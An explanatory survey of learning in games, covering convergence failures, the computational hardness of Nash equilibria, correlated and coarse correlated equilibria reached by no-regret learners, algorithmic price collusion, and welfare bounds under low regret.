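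Learners that don't settle may cycle, or they may play chaotically, meaning that two runs with almost identical starting points end up very different. Milionis and colleagues cite a proof that the replicator dynamic in two-player games can reproduce the chaos of Lorenz's equations, a simplified weather model.

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) studied how common chaos is by generating games with random payoffs and simulating learners playing them. Some runs reached a fixed point, while others cycled or became chaotic. For games with many actions, they also calculated the range of settings in which learning converges to a stable point, and found that it shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. This is good evidence that convergence is unusual in complicated games without any special structure. It is weaker evidence about the many real games that do have structure.

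### Will the players get there eventually?

Research on the complexity of computing Nash equilibria makes it much harder to accept the argument, often made by defenders of the concept, that players will eventually reach an equilibrium.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with this property, and researchers loosely use the same name for search problems. Finding a Nash equilibrium is a search problem, and it is among the hardest in another class, PPAD. A typical PPAD problem involves a vast set of rooms, each with at most one entrance and one exit, and a short program that gives the neighbours of any room. Starting from a room with an exit but no entrance, the task is to find another room where a path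 begins or ends. Such a room must exist because the path from the first room has to stop somewhere, but it may be exponentially many rooms away.

In 2006 Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that every problem of this kind can be turned into the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium. Chen and Deng then showed that this is true even for two-player games. Finding an approximate equilibrium is just as hard if the permitted error shrinks in inverse proportion to a suitable power of the game's size.

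If a learning rule took little computation and brought players close to equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds in every game, a computer could solve every problem in PPAD quickly by simulating the players. If no fast method for solving these problems exists, any rule that takes little computation will need more than a polynomial number of rounds in some games. In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) make the related point that in biology, even if an equilibrium attracts a population, the approach may be too slow to expect real populations to be near it.

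This applies to the worst games, and many others are easy to solve. It also assumes that P and PPAD are different, which nobody has proved. A proof would also show that P and NP are different. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue of that claim, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as long considered a warm-up for the P versus NP question. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reported OpenAI's announcement in October that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about hard problems, but the PPAD results don't depend on it.

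### A game whose equilibria form a loop

Hardness doesn't rule out that players converge after an extremely long time. Neither does Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, because it covers only players who ignore each other's payoffs. Milionis and colleagues therefore allowed the rule to use every detail of the game. They required only that it be continuous and deterministic, and that the next move depend solely on the current strategies.

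They used a game that Kohlberg and Mertens had introduced in 1986. The pure equilibria are in bold.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | **1, 1** | 0, −1 | **−1, 1** |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | **0, 0** | **−1, 0** |
| **Bottom** | **1, −1** | **0, −1** | −2, −2 |

At Top–Left, the column player earns the same from Right, so Top–Right is also an equilibrium, and so is any mixture of Left and Right against Top. From Top–Right, the row player can move to Middle without earning less. Alternating such moves leads through Middle–Centre, Bottom–Centre and Bottom–Left back to Top–Left. The equilibria form a closed loop of six edges, and the game has no others.

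The set of all strategy pairs has no holes, but the loop surrounds one. If every starting point flowed smoothly and stably onto the loop, the flow would turn a solid shape into a ring without tearing it, which is as impossible as pulling a drum's skin onto its rim without making a hole. Some starting points must therefore stay away from the loop forever. Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with the Conley index, a tool from topology that compares the holes in an attractor with those in the whole space.

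The result depends on a strong definition of convergence. A state is chain recurrent if the rule, combined with arbitrarily small nudges, can bring the players back to it. Milionis and colleagues require the chain recurrent states to be exactly the Nash equilibria. Suppose a rule moves the players straight towards one chosen equilibrium on the loop, stopping if they meet another equilibrium on the way. The players always end up at an equilibrium, but the rule fails the requirement because small nudges could carry them along the loop, where every point is at rest, and then push them off it. The rule would then bring them back to the chosen equilibrium, completing a cycle through states that are chain recurrent but not equilibria.

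The theorem also has a version for approximate equilibria. In this game, the strategy pairs from which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy form a thick ring, and they still form a ring if the payoffs change slightly. So in a whole range of games, no rule can converge to the full set of approximate equilibria. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the permitted gain can be as large as about 0.09. But players in most of these games could still converge to a single exact equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't prevent them from reaching a good approximation.

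Piliouras (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, has since found the same kind of obstacle for local equilibria, where no player gains from a small change of strategy.

### The 2026 correction

The loop exists only because of exact ties between payoffs. Game theorists call a two-player game degenerate if some mixture of $k$ actions has more than $k$ pure best replies. Here the single action Top has two, Left and Right. Almost any small change to the payoffs removes such ties. In the published version of the theorem, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) conjectured that the impossibility extends to non-degenerate games under assumptions about computational complexity.

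Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) addressed that conjecture in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. They stressed that the theorem depends heavily on degeneracy and on its strong definition of convergence. Convergent rules do exist for all non-degenerate games, and the paper describes two families of such rules.

The simplest rule picks one equilibrium and moves the players straight towards it from any starting point. A second family of rules can lead to any of the equilibria, depending on where the players start. It relies on Robert Wilson's 1971 theorem that a non-degenerate game has an odd number of equilibria. In the battle of the sexes, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the row and column players go to the opera. The equilibria are at (0, 0), (2/3, 1/3) and (1, 1). A rule of this kind can divide the strategy space along the line $p+q=1$, which passes through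 the mixed equilibrium at (2/3, 1/3). Players on the line move towards that equilibrium, those above it end up at the opera, and those below it end up at the football. Near the line, the rule blends these directions so that the motion stays continuous.

These rules seem useless as models of learning, because a player has to know the equilibria to follow them. Biggar and colleagues formalized this objection and proved theorems about it. They call a rule locally tractable if a computer can compute each step in polynomial time, however many steps the players need.

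One step of the straight-line rule gives a line that passes through the equilibrium. A single number $\lambda$ describes both players' strategies along that line, so in a two-player game the conditions for equilibrium become quadratic inequalities in $\lambda$. A computer can solve these quickly by sorting their roots. An algorithm that computed one step quickly could therefore be used to find the equilibrium quickly, which would imply that P = PPAD.

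The test for the other family picks a random starting point and checks whether the direction of motion there points at an equilibrium. It always does if the game has only one equilibrium, but almost never does if there are several, because of the blending. A fast way to compute one step would therefore let us quickly determine whether a game has more than one equilibrium, which is an NP-hard problem. NP would then equal RP, the class of problems that fast randomized programs can solve with only a limited kind of error. Researchers consider this very unlikely.

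Biggar and colleagues also proved a more general result about Lyapunov functions, which are measures of progress that improve at every step until the players reach equilibrium. If both the steps and the measure were easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would become a form of local search, in which a program keeps making improvements until none is left. PPAD would then equal CLS, a class that most researchers believe is smaller.

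Their Impossibility Conjecture, which drops the requirement of a computable measure, is that if a locally tractable rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. It appears to be still open as of early December 2026. Biggar and colleagues find it very plausible, mainly because seventy years of searching have produced no such rule. This is some evidence for the conjecture, but much of the search was for simple, natural rules, whereas the conjecture covers every rule that a computer could follow efficiently.

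They also explain why a proof may be difficult. The usual strategy would be to query a supposed rule at a moderate number of points and use the answers to find an equilibrium. But an adversary could answer with tiny steps of a well-known rule that can cycle forever, which the person asking could have computed without help. The adversary can always complete these answers into a rule that converges, by making it jump straight to an equilibrium everywhere except very close to the queried points. If P and PPAD differ, the answers don't reveal the equilibrium. A proof would therefore need to examine how the rule computes its steps.

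### Where learning does converge

Convergence theorems cover games with special structure. One example is two-player zero-sum games, where the theorems apply at least to average play. Fictitious play also converges in two-player games where one player has only two actions.

The other main case is the potential game, a class that Monderer and Shapley introduced in 1996. These games have a single function $\Phi$ that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player switches alone:

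$$\Phi(b_i,a_{-i})-\Phi(a)\;=\;u_i(b_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a),$$

where $a$ is the combination of actions before the switch and $b_i$ is player $i$'s new action.

The battle of the sexes has such a function. Its value is 2 when the players meet at either venue, 1 when each goes alone to their own favourite, and 0 when each goes alone to the other's favourite. If the players take turns improving their own payoffs, every move raises $\Phi$, so they must stop at an equilibrium. Shapley's game can't have a potential, because each of the six switches in its circuit raises the mover's payoff from 0 to 1, and $\Phi$ would have to be 6 higher when play returned to its starting point.

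Traffic games, in which a driver's delay on each road depends on how many others use it, are also potential games. Drivers who keep switching to faster routes, one at a time, will eventually reach an equilibrium. But this can take exponentially many switches, and they may reach an equilibrium where everyone's journey is longer than in another equilibrium.

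## What do players without regret converge to?

Several simple learning rules, including multiplicative weights and regret matching, keep regret low in every game, even when the players never settle on a Nash equilibrium. When all the players use such rules, the record of their joint play approaches a set of outcomes called the coarse correlated equilibria. Rules that keep a stricter kind of regret low bring the record to the correlated equilibria, a smaller set that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Both sets contain every Nash equilibrium and usually many other outcomes, some of which are better for everyone and some of which consist of actions that no sensible player would choose.

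### Acting on a shared signal

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs are:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each swerves with probability 2/3. They then crash one time in nine, and each earns 14/3 on average, or about 4.67.

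Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only what that driver should do. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and earns 7 by obeying, versus 6 by swerving. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so swerving earns an average of 4 and going straight earns 3.5. Both drivers therefore do best by obeying, and each earns 5 on average. Drivers who randomize independently can't produce this distribution, because if both sometimes go straight, they sometimes crash.

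Let $\mu(a)$ be the probability that the mediator picks the combination of actions $a$. It is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\mu(a_i,a_{-i})\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\big]\ge 0.$$

No player gains by switching after seeing the recommendation. A coarse correlated equilibrium has to pass a weaker test, in which the player must commit to a fixed action $b_i$ before seeing anything:

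$$\sum_{a}\mu(a)\big[u_i(a)-u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\big]\ge 0.$$

A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which one player's recommendation carries no information about the others'. In chicken, the conditions for correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium are equivalent, because each driver has only two actions and committing to one makes a difference only when the mediator recommends the other. With three or more actions, the coarse condition can be much weaker.

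Both conditions are lists of linear inequalities in the probabilities $\mu(a)$, so given a payoff table, a linear program can quickly find a correlated equilibrium, including the one with the highest total payoff. In chicken, this equilibrium puts probability 1/2 on both drivers swerving and 1/4 on each of the two outcomes where only one driver swerves, which gives each driver 5.25 on average. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players. Any mixture of correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so in the battle of the sexes, the couple can toss a coin to choose between the opera and the football. This gives each of them 1.5 on average, compared with 2/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

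In Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play cycles through the six outcomes that aren't ties. Choosing among those six outcomes with equal probability is a correlated equilibrium, and it gives each player an expected payoff of 1/2, compared with 1/3 in the game's only Nash equilibrium. A player told to throw Rock knows that the opponent is equally likely to throw Paper or Scissors, so Rock wins half the time. Scissors would also win half the time and Paper would never win, so the player has no reason to disobey.

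### Why low regret leads there

Learners don't need a mediator, because they all react to the same history, and this correlates their actions. Let $\mu^T(a)$ be the fraction of the first $T$ rounds in which they played the combination $a$. Take any rule $\varphi$ that replaces each of player $i$'s actions with another. Grouping the rounds by what happened in them gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(\varphi(a_i^t),a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a^t)\big]=\sum_a\mu^T(a)\big[u_i(\varphi(a_i),a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big].$$

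The left side is what the player would have gained per round by following $\varphi$. The right side is what the player would gain if a mediator used $\mu^T$ to make recommendations.

External regret covers only rules that replace every action with the same one. If every player's external regret is at most $\varepsilon$ per round, then by the equation no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by committing to a fixed action, so $\mu^T$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the record approaches the set of exact coarse correlated equilibria, because any limit of the records must satisfy the inequalities exactly.

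Swap regret allows every rule $\varphi$. For example, a player might ask, "What if I had thrown Scissors every time I threw Rock, and Rock every time I threw Paper?" If all players' swap regret per round goes to zero, then by the same argument the record converges to the set of correlated equilibria.

Other choices of deviations give other concepts. For any set $\Phi$ of replacement rules, the $\Phi$-regret is

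$$\mathrm{Reg}_i^{\Phi}(T)=\max_{\varphi\in\Phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(\varphi(a_i^t),a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a^t)\big],$$

and a $\Phi$-equilibrium is a distribution from which no rule in $\Phi$ gains anything. A player with ten actions has ten constant rules but ten billion rules in all. Adding rules to $\Phi$ can only remove equilibria, and it usually makes learning harder.

### The average and the day

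These theorems concern the whole record of play, not what the players do in a particular round. In Shapley's game, the record might put equal weight on six outcomes while the players stay at one of them for thousands of rounds. The record may also keep moving within the set of equilibria without settling on one. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues make the same point about evolving populations, where low regret justifies a long history as a whole but not the population at any given time.

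Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, built an extreme case in which six players with two actions each follow the replicator dynamic. From certain symmetric starting points, their strategies move chaotically, yet their swap regret per round falls in proportion to $1/T$ and each player's average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium. In simulations, tiny disturbances broke the symmetry and sent the players to different cycles. Which cycle they reached depended on the exact disturbance, so their behavior was no easier to predict.

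### Low regret with only bad actions

Low external regret doesn't even rule out obviously bad choices. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) describes a game in which two players each earn 1 if they match on A or B and nothing otherwise. Each action also has a copy, A′ or B′, which counts as the same letter but gives its user 0.1 less. The row player's payoffs are below, and the column player's are symmetric.

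| | A | B | A′ | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **A′** | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| **B′** | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the other players do. Here, A strictly dominates A′, and B strictly dominates B′. If the players use (A′, A′) half the time and (B′, B′) the other half, each earns 0.9. A player who committed to either A or B would match only half the time and earn 0.5. This mix is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, although it consists entirely of strictly dominated actions. Requiring no swap regret rules it out, because a player would gain 0.1 every round by replacing A′ with A and B′ with B.

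Ordinary learners would not end up there. Multiplicative weights shrinks the odds of A′ relative to A by the same factor every round. Regret matching plays only actions with positive regret, as long as there are any. The average regret per round for A′ is always 0.1 below that for A, so A′ can't have positive regret once the largest average regret falls below 0.1. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk proved that a family of similar rules abandons strictly dominated actions.

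But one can write a no-regret rule that alternates between the copies A′ and B′ as long as the partner does the same, and switches permanently to multiplicative weights if the partner ever departs. Its regret stays low against any opponent, yet two learners that follow it use dominated actions forever. Piliouras and colleagues proved that such learners exist even in simple traffic games, where each learner knows nothing about the others' payoffs. These rules are contrived, so they are weak evidence of how typical learners behave. But because they exist, a proof of low external regret is not enough to show that a program plays sensibly.

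The gap matters more when sellers use algorithms to set prices. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and a single customer buys from whichever is cheaper, choosing at random if their prices are equal. Competition should push the price down to almost nothing. But suppose the sellers' prices match in every round, and are 2 half the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 8 a quarter of the time. The average price is 4, so each seller earns 2 on average. If one seller switched to a fixed price, just under 2 would always win the sale, just under 4 would win it half the time, and just under 8 would win it a quarter of the time. Each of these earns just under 2, and no other fixed price does better, so the sellers have no external regret. Extending the pattern to 16, 32 and so on raises their earnings without limit. The sellers do have swap regret, because a seller who charged just under 8 whenever it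 would have charged 8 would nearly double its earnings from those rounds.

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves a similar result for a more realistic market, in which customers shift gradually towards the cheaper seller but must buy from one of the two. Learners with low external regret can keep prices in this market arbitrarily high. Researchers often study this kind of market because Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning programs in it raised their prices without communicating, typically capturing about 70% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion.

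Nisan and Zerah also identified a large class of learners that can't collude in this way. These learners, called domination-avoiding, eventually almost never play an action that has done worse than some other action in nearly every round so far. Fictitious play, multiplicative weights and every rule with low swap regret are domination-avoiding. Two sellers that use such rules end up charging close to the competitive price nearly all the time. The Q-learning programs are not domination-avoiding, because they account for how a price cut now will affect later rounds. Low swap regret therefore helps customers here by lowering what the sellers earn.

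In *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, Brandl (2026) traces the difference between correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium to how they treat an exact duplicate of an action. Suppose a row player earns 1 for Top against Left or for Bottom against Right, and 0 otherwise. The mediator always recommends Top, while the column player goes Left or Right with equal probability. Top and Bottom both earn 1/2 on average, so the row player has no reason to disobey. Now suppose the row player also has an exact duplicate of Top, which the mediator recommends only when the column player is going Right. A row player who hears that recommendation can infer this and do better by switching to Bottom. The new distribution is therefore not a correlated equilibrium, but it is still a coarse one, because a player who commits before hearing the recommendation can't use the information.

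Brandl proves that correlated equilibrium is the only concept that meets a short list of conditions. It never recommends an action that another single action strictly dominates, and it allows a split between duplicate actions if both carry the same information. It also treats uncertainty about the payoffs consistently, so a distribution acceptable in each of two games is still acceptable when the players don't know which of the two they are in. The remaining conditions are technical. Coarse correlated equilibrium is the only concept that allows every split between duplicates and guarantees only that an action is recommended if it dominates all the others. A concept that allows every split and also never recommends a dominated action must violate one of the other conditions.

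### Learning to play rationalizable actions

Removing dominated actions can make further actions dominated. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2021) works through a famous example, George Akerlof's market for used cars. A car is equally likely to be worth $1,000, $500 or nothing to a buyer, who can't tell which. Its owner knows, and would sell a good car only for $800 or more and a middling one only for $400 or more. The average car is worth $500, so no buyer should pay more than that. The owners of good cars therefore leave, which lowers the average value to $250, and then the owners of middling cars leave too, so only worthless cars remain.

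Actions that survive this kind of repeated elimination are called rationalizable. An exact correlated equilibrium uses only rationalizable actions, but learners reach only approximate equilibria, which can consist entirely of actions that repeated elimination would remove. This can happen in a chain of actions where the first is dominated outright, the second makes sense only if somebody sometimes plays the first, the third only if somebody sometimes plays the second, and so on. A small weight on the first action can justify twice that weight on the second, which justifies twice as much again on the third. The only real mistake is playing the first action, which has a tiny weight. With $A$ actions, the error has to fall to around $2^{-A}$ before an approximate correlated equilibrium is sure to include any rationalizable actions.

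Wu and colleagues proved that, in one family of games, a large class of standard no-regret rules needs exponentially many rounds to eliminate such a chain, and that rules with low swap regret are similarly slow. This is compatible with Nisan and Zerah's theorem, which guarantees only that the actions eventually disappear. The delay occurs because the rules keep counting old payoffs, so an action that did well while other players were still making mistakes keeps its good record long after the mistakes have stopped. Wu and colleagues therefore designed a rule that gradually reduces the weight of old payoffs. When all players use it, they abandon the whole chain in a polynomial number of rounds.

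That rule doesn't guarantee low regret, so it need not lead to an equilibrium. In *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2022) showed how players can learn an equilibrium that is also rationalizable. Their players know nothing about the game and observe only their own noisy payoffs. Finding every rationalizable action from such payoffs can take a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of players. With ten players and five actions each, any one player's opponents can combine their actions in 5⁹, or nearly two million, ways.

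Finding a single rationalizable action for each player is much easier. The players start with any actions, and each repeatedly switches to a best reply to the others' latest actions. If those actions survive $l$ rounds of elimination, a best reply to them survives at least $l+1$, so after enough repetitions everyone has a rationalizable action. The players then run multiplicative weights starting from these actions, which keeps nearly all the probability on rationalizable actions. At the end they drop any action with a small probability. A version with low swap regret finds correlated equilibria instead of coarse ones. The number of trials is polynomial in the number of players, the number of actions and the precision required.

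This repair works well in games where elimination removes many actions. In the game with the copies, elimination leaves only A and B. In chicken, every action is rationalizable, so elimination removes nothing and the players could still end up at any of the game's correlated equilibria.

### What low swap regret costs

A player can get low swap regret by running several learners with low external regret at once. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published the best-known way of doing this in 2007. The player keeps a separate learner for each action $b$, and each learner proposes a mixed strategy $q_b$. The player then uses the mixed strategy $p$ that satisfies

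$$p(a)=\sum_b p(b)\,q_b(a),$$

so that choosing an action directly is the same as first choosing a learner with probability $p(b)$ and then following its proposal. Suppose the learner for A proposes A 90% of the time, and the learner for B proposes A 30% of the time. Then $p(A)$ must equal $0.9\,p(A)+0.3\,(1-p(A))$, which gives 75%.

After each round, the learner for $b$ receives the payoffs multiplied by $p(b)$, its share of the round. Because its external regret is low, replacing $b$ with any one other action would have gained the player little. A swap rule makes one such replacement for each action, so the player's swap regret is at most the sum of the learners' external regrets.

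Adding up so many regrets increases the number of rounds needed. With $N$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, external regret falls to $\varepsilon$ per round after about $(\ln N)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Swap regret takes about $N$ times as long with Blum and Mansour's method. For 1,000 actions and a regret of 0.2, that is roughly 170 rounds for external regret and 170,000 for swap regret, ignoring constant factors. Blum and Mansour asked whether a player who can use mixed strategies could do better.

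The answer is yes, as two papers independently showed in 2023 with nearly the same algorithm: *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, by Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, and *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, by Peng and Rubinstein. The algorithm runs learners at $d$ levels. The learner at the top level rarely changes its strategy. Each time it does, a new learner starts at the second level and makes $M$ updates before the top one changes again. Each lower level likewise starts a new learner whenever the level above it changes. In each round, the player mixes the current strategies of all $d$ levels equally.

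To see why this works, consider a period in which the strategy at some level stays fixed. Any swap rule also turns it into one fixed strategy for that whole period. The learner one level down started at the beginning of the period and has low external regret, so it already earns nearly as much as that replacement would. What the player might have gained by swapping at one level is therefore nearly all accounted for by the earnings of the next. Only the bottom level has nothing below it, and it makes up just $1/d$ of the mixture. If $M$ updates are enough for an external regret of $\varepsilon$, the swap regret after $M^d$ rounds is at most

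$$\varepsilon+\frac1d .$$

The number of rounds no longer depends directly on the number of actions, but it grows exponentially with the precision. For a swap regret of 0.2 with 1,000 actions, the new method would need more than $10^{22}$ rounds, compared with 170,000 for the old one. The new method needs fewer rounds only when the number of actions is astronomical. Both teams also proved that any method needs either a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of actions, or one that grows exponentially with some power of $1/\varepsilon$.

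### Games in tree form

Games that take several moves do have astronomically many actions, because a correlated equilibrium recommends a complete plan at the start of the game, and each plan counts as an action. Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game, has more than $10^{86}$ plans, so Blum and Mansour's method would need more than $10^{86}$ rounds. The 2023 method can use CFR as its basic learner, and for a fixed permitted error it needs a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the tree. It was the first efficient way to approximate correlated equilibria in such games. The result is still theoretical, since reaching a regret of 0.2 in Leduc would take more than $10^{31}$ rounds.

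Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that every learner needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case if the permitted swap regret shrinks as a suitable inverse power of the game's size. This holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power and the opponent fixes its moves in advance.

This theorem concerns a learner facing an adversary, so it leaves open whether a computer that knows the whole game could find a correlated equilibrium another way. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) partly answered that question in November in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*. With the help of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, they showed that finding an exact correlated equilibrium of a game in tree form belongs to PPAD, so it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium.

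The method first finds an approximate Nash equilibrium, which is itself a PPAD problem. It then picks a list of plan combinations, short enough to write down, that preserves what every player could gain by deviating. Finally, it adjusts the probabilities on that list until no player can gain by deviating. In Kuhn poker, where each player has 64 plans, the list would contain at most 85 of the 4,096 possible pairs.

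If a program has to produce a list about that short, the problem is also PPAD-hard, even with two players. Anagnostides and colleagues proved similar hardness results for broader classes of games and concluded that correlated equilibria are not generally easier to find than Nash equilibria. Some of their results assume a conjecture about PPAD for which OpenAI has since announced a proof. It is still unknown whether the tree-form problem is hard when the answer may be a longer list or some other description. Finding a good equilibrium is harder still. Cheval and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether any correlated equilibrium reaches a given total payoff takes exponential time in the worst case.

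Researchers have therefore looked for smaller sets of deviations that learners can handle. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, which von Stengel and Forges introduced in 2008, the mediator reveals each recommendation only when the player reaches the decision it concerns, so a player tempted to disobey knows less about what the others will do. *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022) gives a learning rule for this concept under which each player's total regret grows only as $T^{1/4}$, so the regret per round falls as $T^{-3/4}$. Earlier rules achieved $T^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, the new rule brings regret per round down to 0.001 in ten thousand rounds rather than a million.

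A linear correlated equilibrium is a stricter test because no player can gain from any deviation that is a linear function of their strategy. The table covers games in tree form, with the strictest test last.

| Deviations allowed | Equilibrium | Rounds needed for a small error |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed plan | Coarse correlated | Polynomial |
| Changes made as recommendations arrive | Extensive-form correlated | Polynomial |
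| Linear functions of the strategy | Linear correlated | Polynomial |
| Every function | Correlated | Exponential in the worst case |

### Welfare bounds that need only low regret

Game theorists often want to know how much the players lose by looking after themselves. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost possible. Tim Roughgarden noticed that many proofs of such bounds use only a small part of what equilibrium means, and in 2009 he gave that part a name. A game in which player $i$ has cost $c_i$, and the total cost is $C$, is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if any two outcomes $a$ and $a^*$ satisfy

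$$\lambda\,C(a^*)+\mu\,C(a)\;\ge\;\sum_i c_i(a_i^*,a_{-i}).$$

Here $\mu$ is a number below 1, not a distribution. The right side adds up the cost each player would have if they alone switched from their action in $a$ to their action in $a^*$.

Let $a^*$ be the best outcome, and let the players follow a coarse correlated equilibrium. Player $i$ could commit to the fixed action $a_i^*$ but would not pay less on average by doing so. Adding this up over all the players and applying smoothness gives

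$$\mathbb E[C(a)]\le\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i c_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\Big]\le\lambda\,C(a^*)+\mu\,\mathbb E[C(a)],$$

so the average cost is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the best possible. The only deviations in this argument are fixed actions, which is exactly what external regret covers. The bound therefore holds for any learners with low external regret, whether or not they ever settle. If each of $n$ players still has a regret of $\varepsilon$ per round, the bound rises by only $n\varepsilon/(1-\mu)$.

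In traffic games where the delay on each road is a nonnegative constant plus a nonnegative multiple of the number of users, $\lambda$ is 5/3 and $\mu$ is 1/3, so the total delay of selfish drivers is at most 5/2 times the minimum. A standard example reaches this limit. Three drivers share six roads, $g_1,g_2,g_3$ and $h_1,h_2,h_3$, and each road takes as many minutes as it has users. Driver $i$ can take the short route $g_i,h_i$ or the long route $g_{i+1},h_{i-1},h_{i+1}$, where the numbering wraps around so that 1 follows 3. If all take the short route, nobody shares a road and the total is 6 minutes. If all take the long route, each driver needs 5 minutes, for a total of 15. A driver who switched alone would still need 5, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

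This equilibrium is implausible, however. If the other two drivers each take the long route a fraction $q$ of the time, the short route takes $2+3q$ minutes and the long one $6-q$. The short route is better unless both others always take the long one, so learners who try it even occasionally will soon prefer it. Piliouras and colleagues proved that the worst pure equilibria behind such bounds are unstable in this way, so learners may do much better than the bounds guarantee.

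They also criticize the ratio itself. Suppose two people each choose one of two roads, and each has a delay of 0.01 if they choose the same road and 0.0001 if they don't. If both choose at random, which is a Nash equilibrium, their expected delay is about 50 times the minimum. Adding 1 to every delay lowers the ratio to about 1.005 without changing anyone's incentives. The 5/2 bound doesn't cover the original example because the delay formula there has a negative constant. Formulas estimated from data may also have negative constants.

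The bound also requires regret to be low. Suppose the delay on each of two identical roads is $x^p$ when a fraction $x$ of all drivers use it. Splitting evenly gives everyone a delay of $(1/2)^p$. Drivers who react too strongly to yesterday's delays may all move to the empty road each day and suffer a delay of 1, which is $2^p$ times worse, or 16 times worse when $p=4$. Each driver would have done better by staying on one road, so they have high regret and the bound doesn't apply. Piliouras and colleagues proved that standard learning rules can end up in such a state if their steps are too large for the delays involved.

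### Training programs towards a correlated equilibrium

PSRO chooses the opponents for each new policy by solving a payoff table, usually for a Nash equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues describe joint PSRO, which computes a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium of the table instead. This gives one joint distribution over all players' policies rather than a separate mixture for each player.

In the coarse version, each player then trains a best reply to the distribution of the others' policies. In the correlated version, the player needs a separate reply for each policy the mediator might recommend, because the player learns something different about what the others will do from each recommendation. If none of these replies improves a player's payoff, no other deviation in the full game does either, so the distribution is an equilibrium of the full game as well as of the table.

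The program still has to choose among the table's equilibria. Gemp and colleagues' maximum Gini rule spreads play evenly by minimizing the sum of the squared probabilities. Any game has exactly one equilibrium that does this, and standard software finds it quickly. But the rule ignores how much the players earn. In chicken, joint PSRO could start with only Swerve in its table, find that Straight is a better reply, and add it, which would complete the game. Maximum Gini would then make the drivers crash 15% of the time and earn 4.24 each, less than in the mixed Nash equilibrium. A designer who wanted the best result for both could instead use a linear program to find the equilibrium where each earns 5.25.

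The policies also need the shared signal after training. Gemp and colleagues consider these equilibria better suited to agents that cooperate. Programs from one developer can share a random number before each game, but a program that plays with unfamiliar players has no such signal.

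## Can the long-run motion of learning itself be the solution?

Correlated equilibria describe the average of a long history of play, but not where the players are at a given time or where they are heading. *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proposed defining a game's outcomes as the places where learning ends up. The impossibility theorems show that players often don't reach a Nash equilibrium, although the usual defence of the concept is that they eventually will. Papadimitriou and Piliouras saw this failure as a flaw in the equilibrium concept, whereas many game theorists had seen it as a drawback of learning rules.

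In the battle of the sexes, the replicator dynamic has five resting points, which are the four pure strategy profiles and the mixed equilibrium. The players reach the mixed equilibrium only if they start on one particular line, and the slightest disturbance pushes them off it. Almost every path ends with both people at the opera or both at the football, so by Papadimitriou and Piliouras's standard the game has two outcomes. In matching pennies, the players circle forever, returning to every state they pass through, so every state is an outcome by the same standard.

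### Attractors and near-cycles

An attractor is a minimal set of states that draws in all learning paths starting near it. In the battle of the sexes, both people going to the opera is an attractor. Matching pennies has only one attractor, the whole space of strategies, because learning paths move in loops, and a path that starts near one loop follows its own loop instead of converging to the first.

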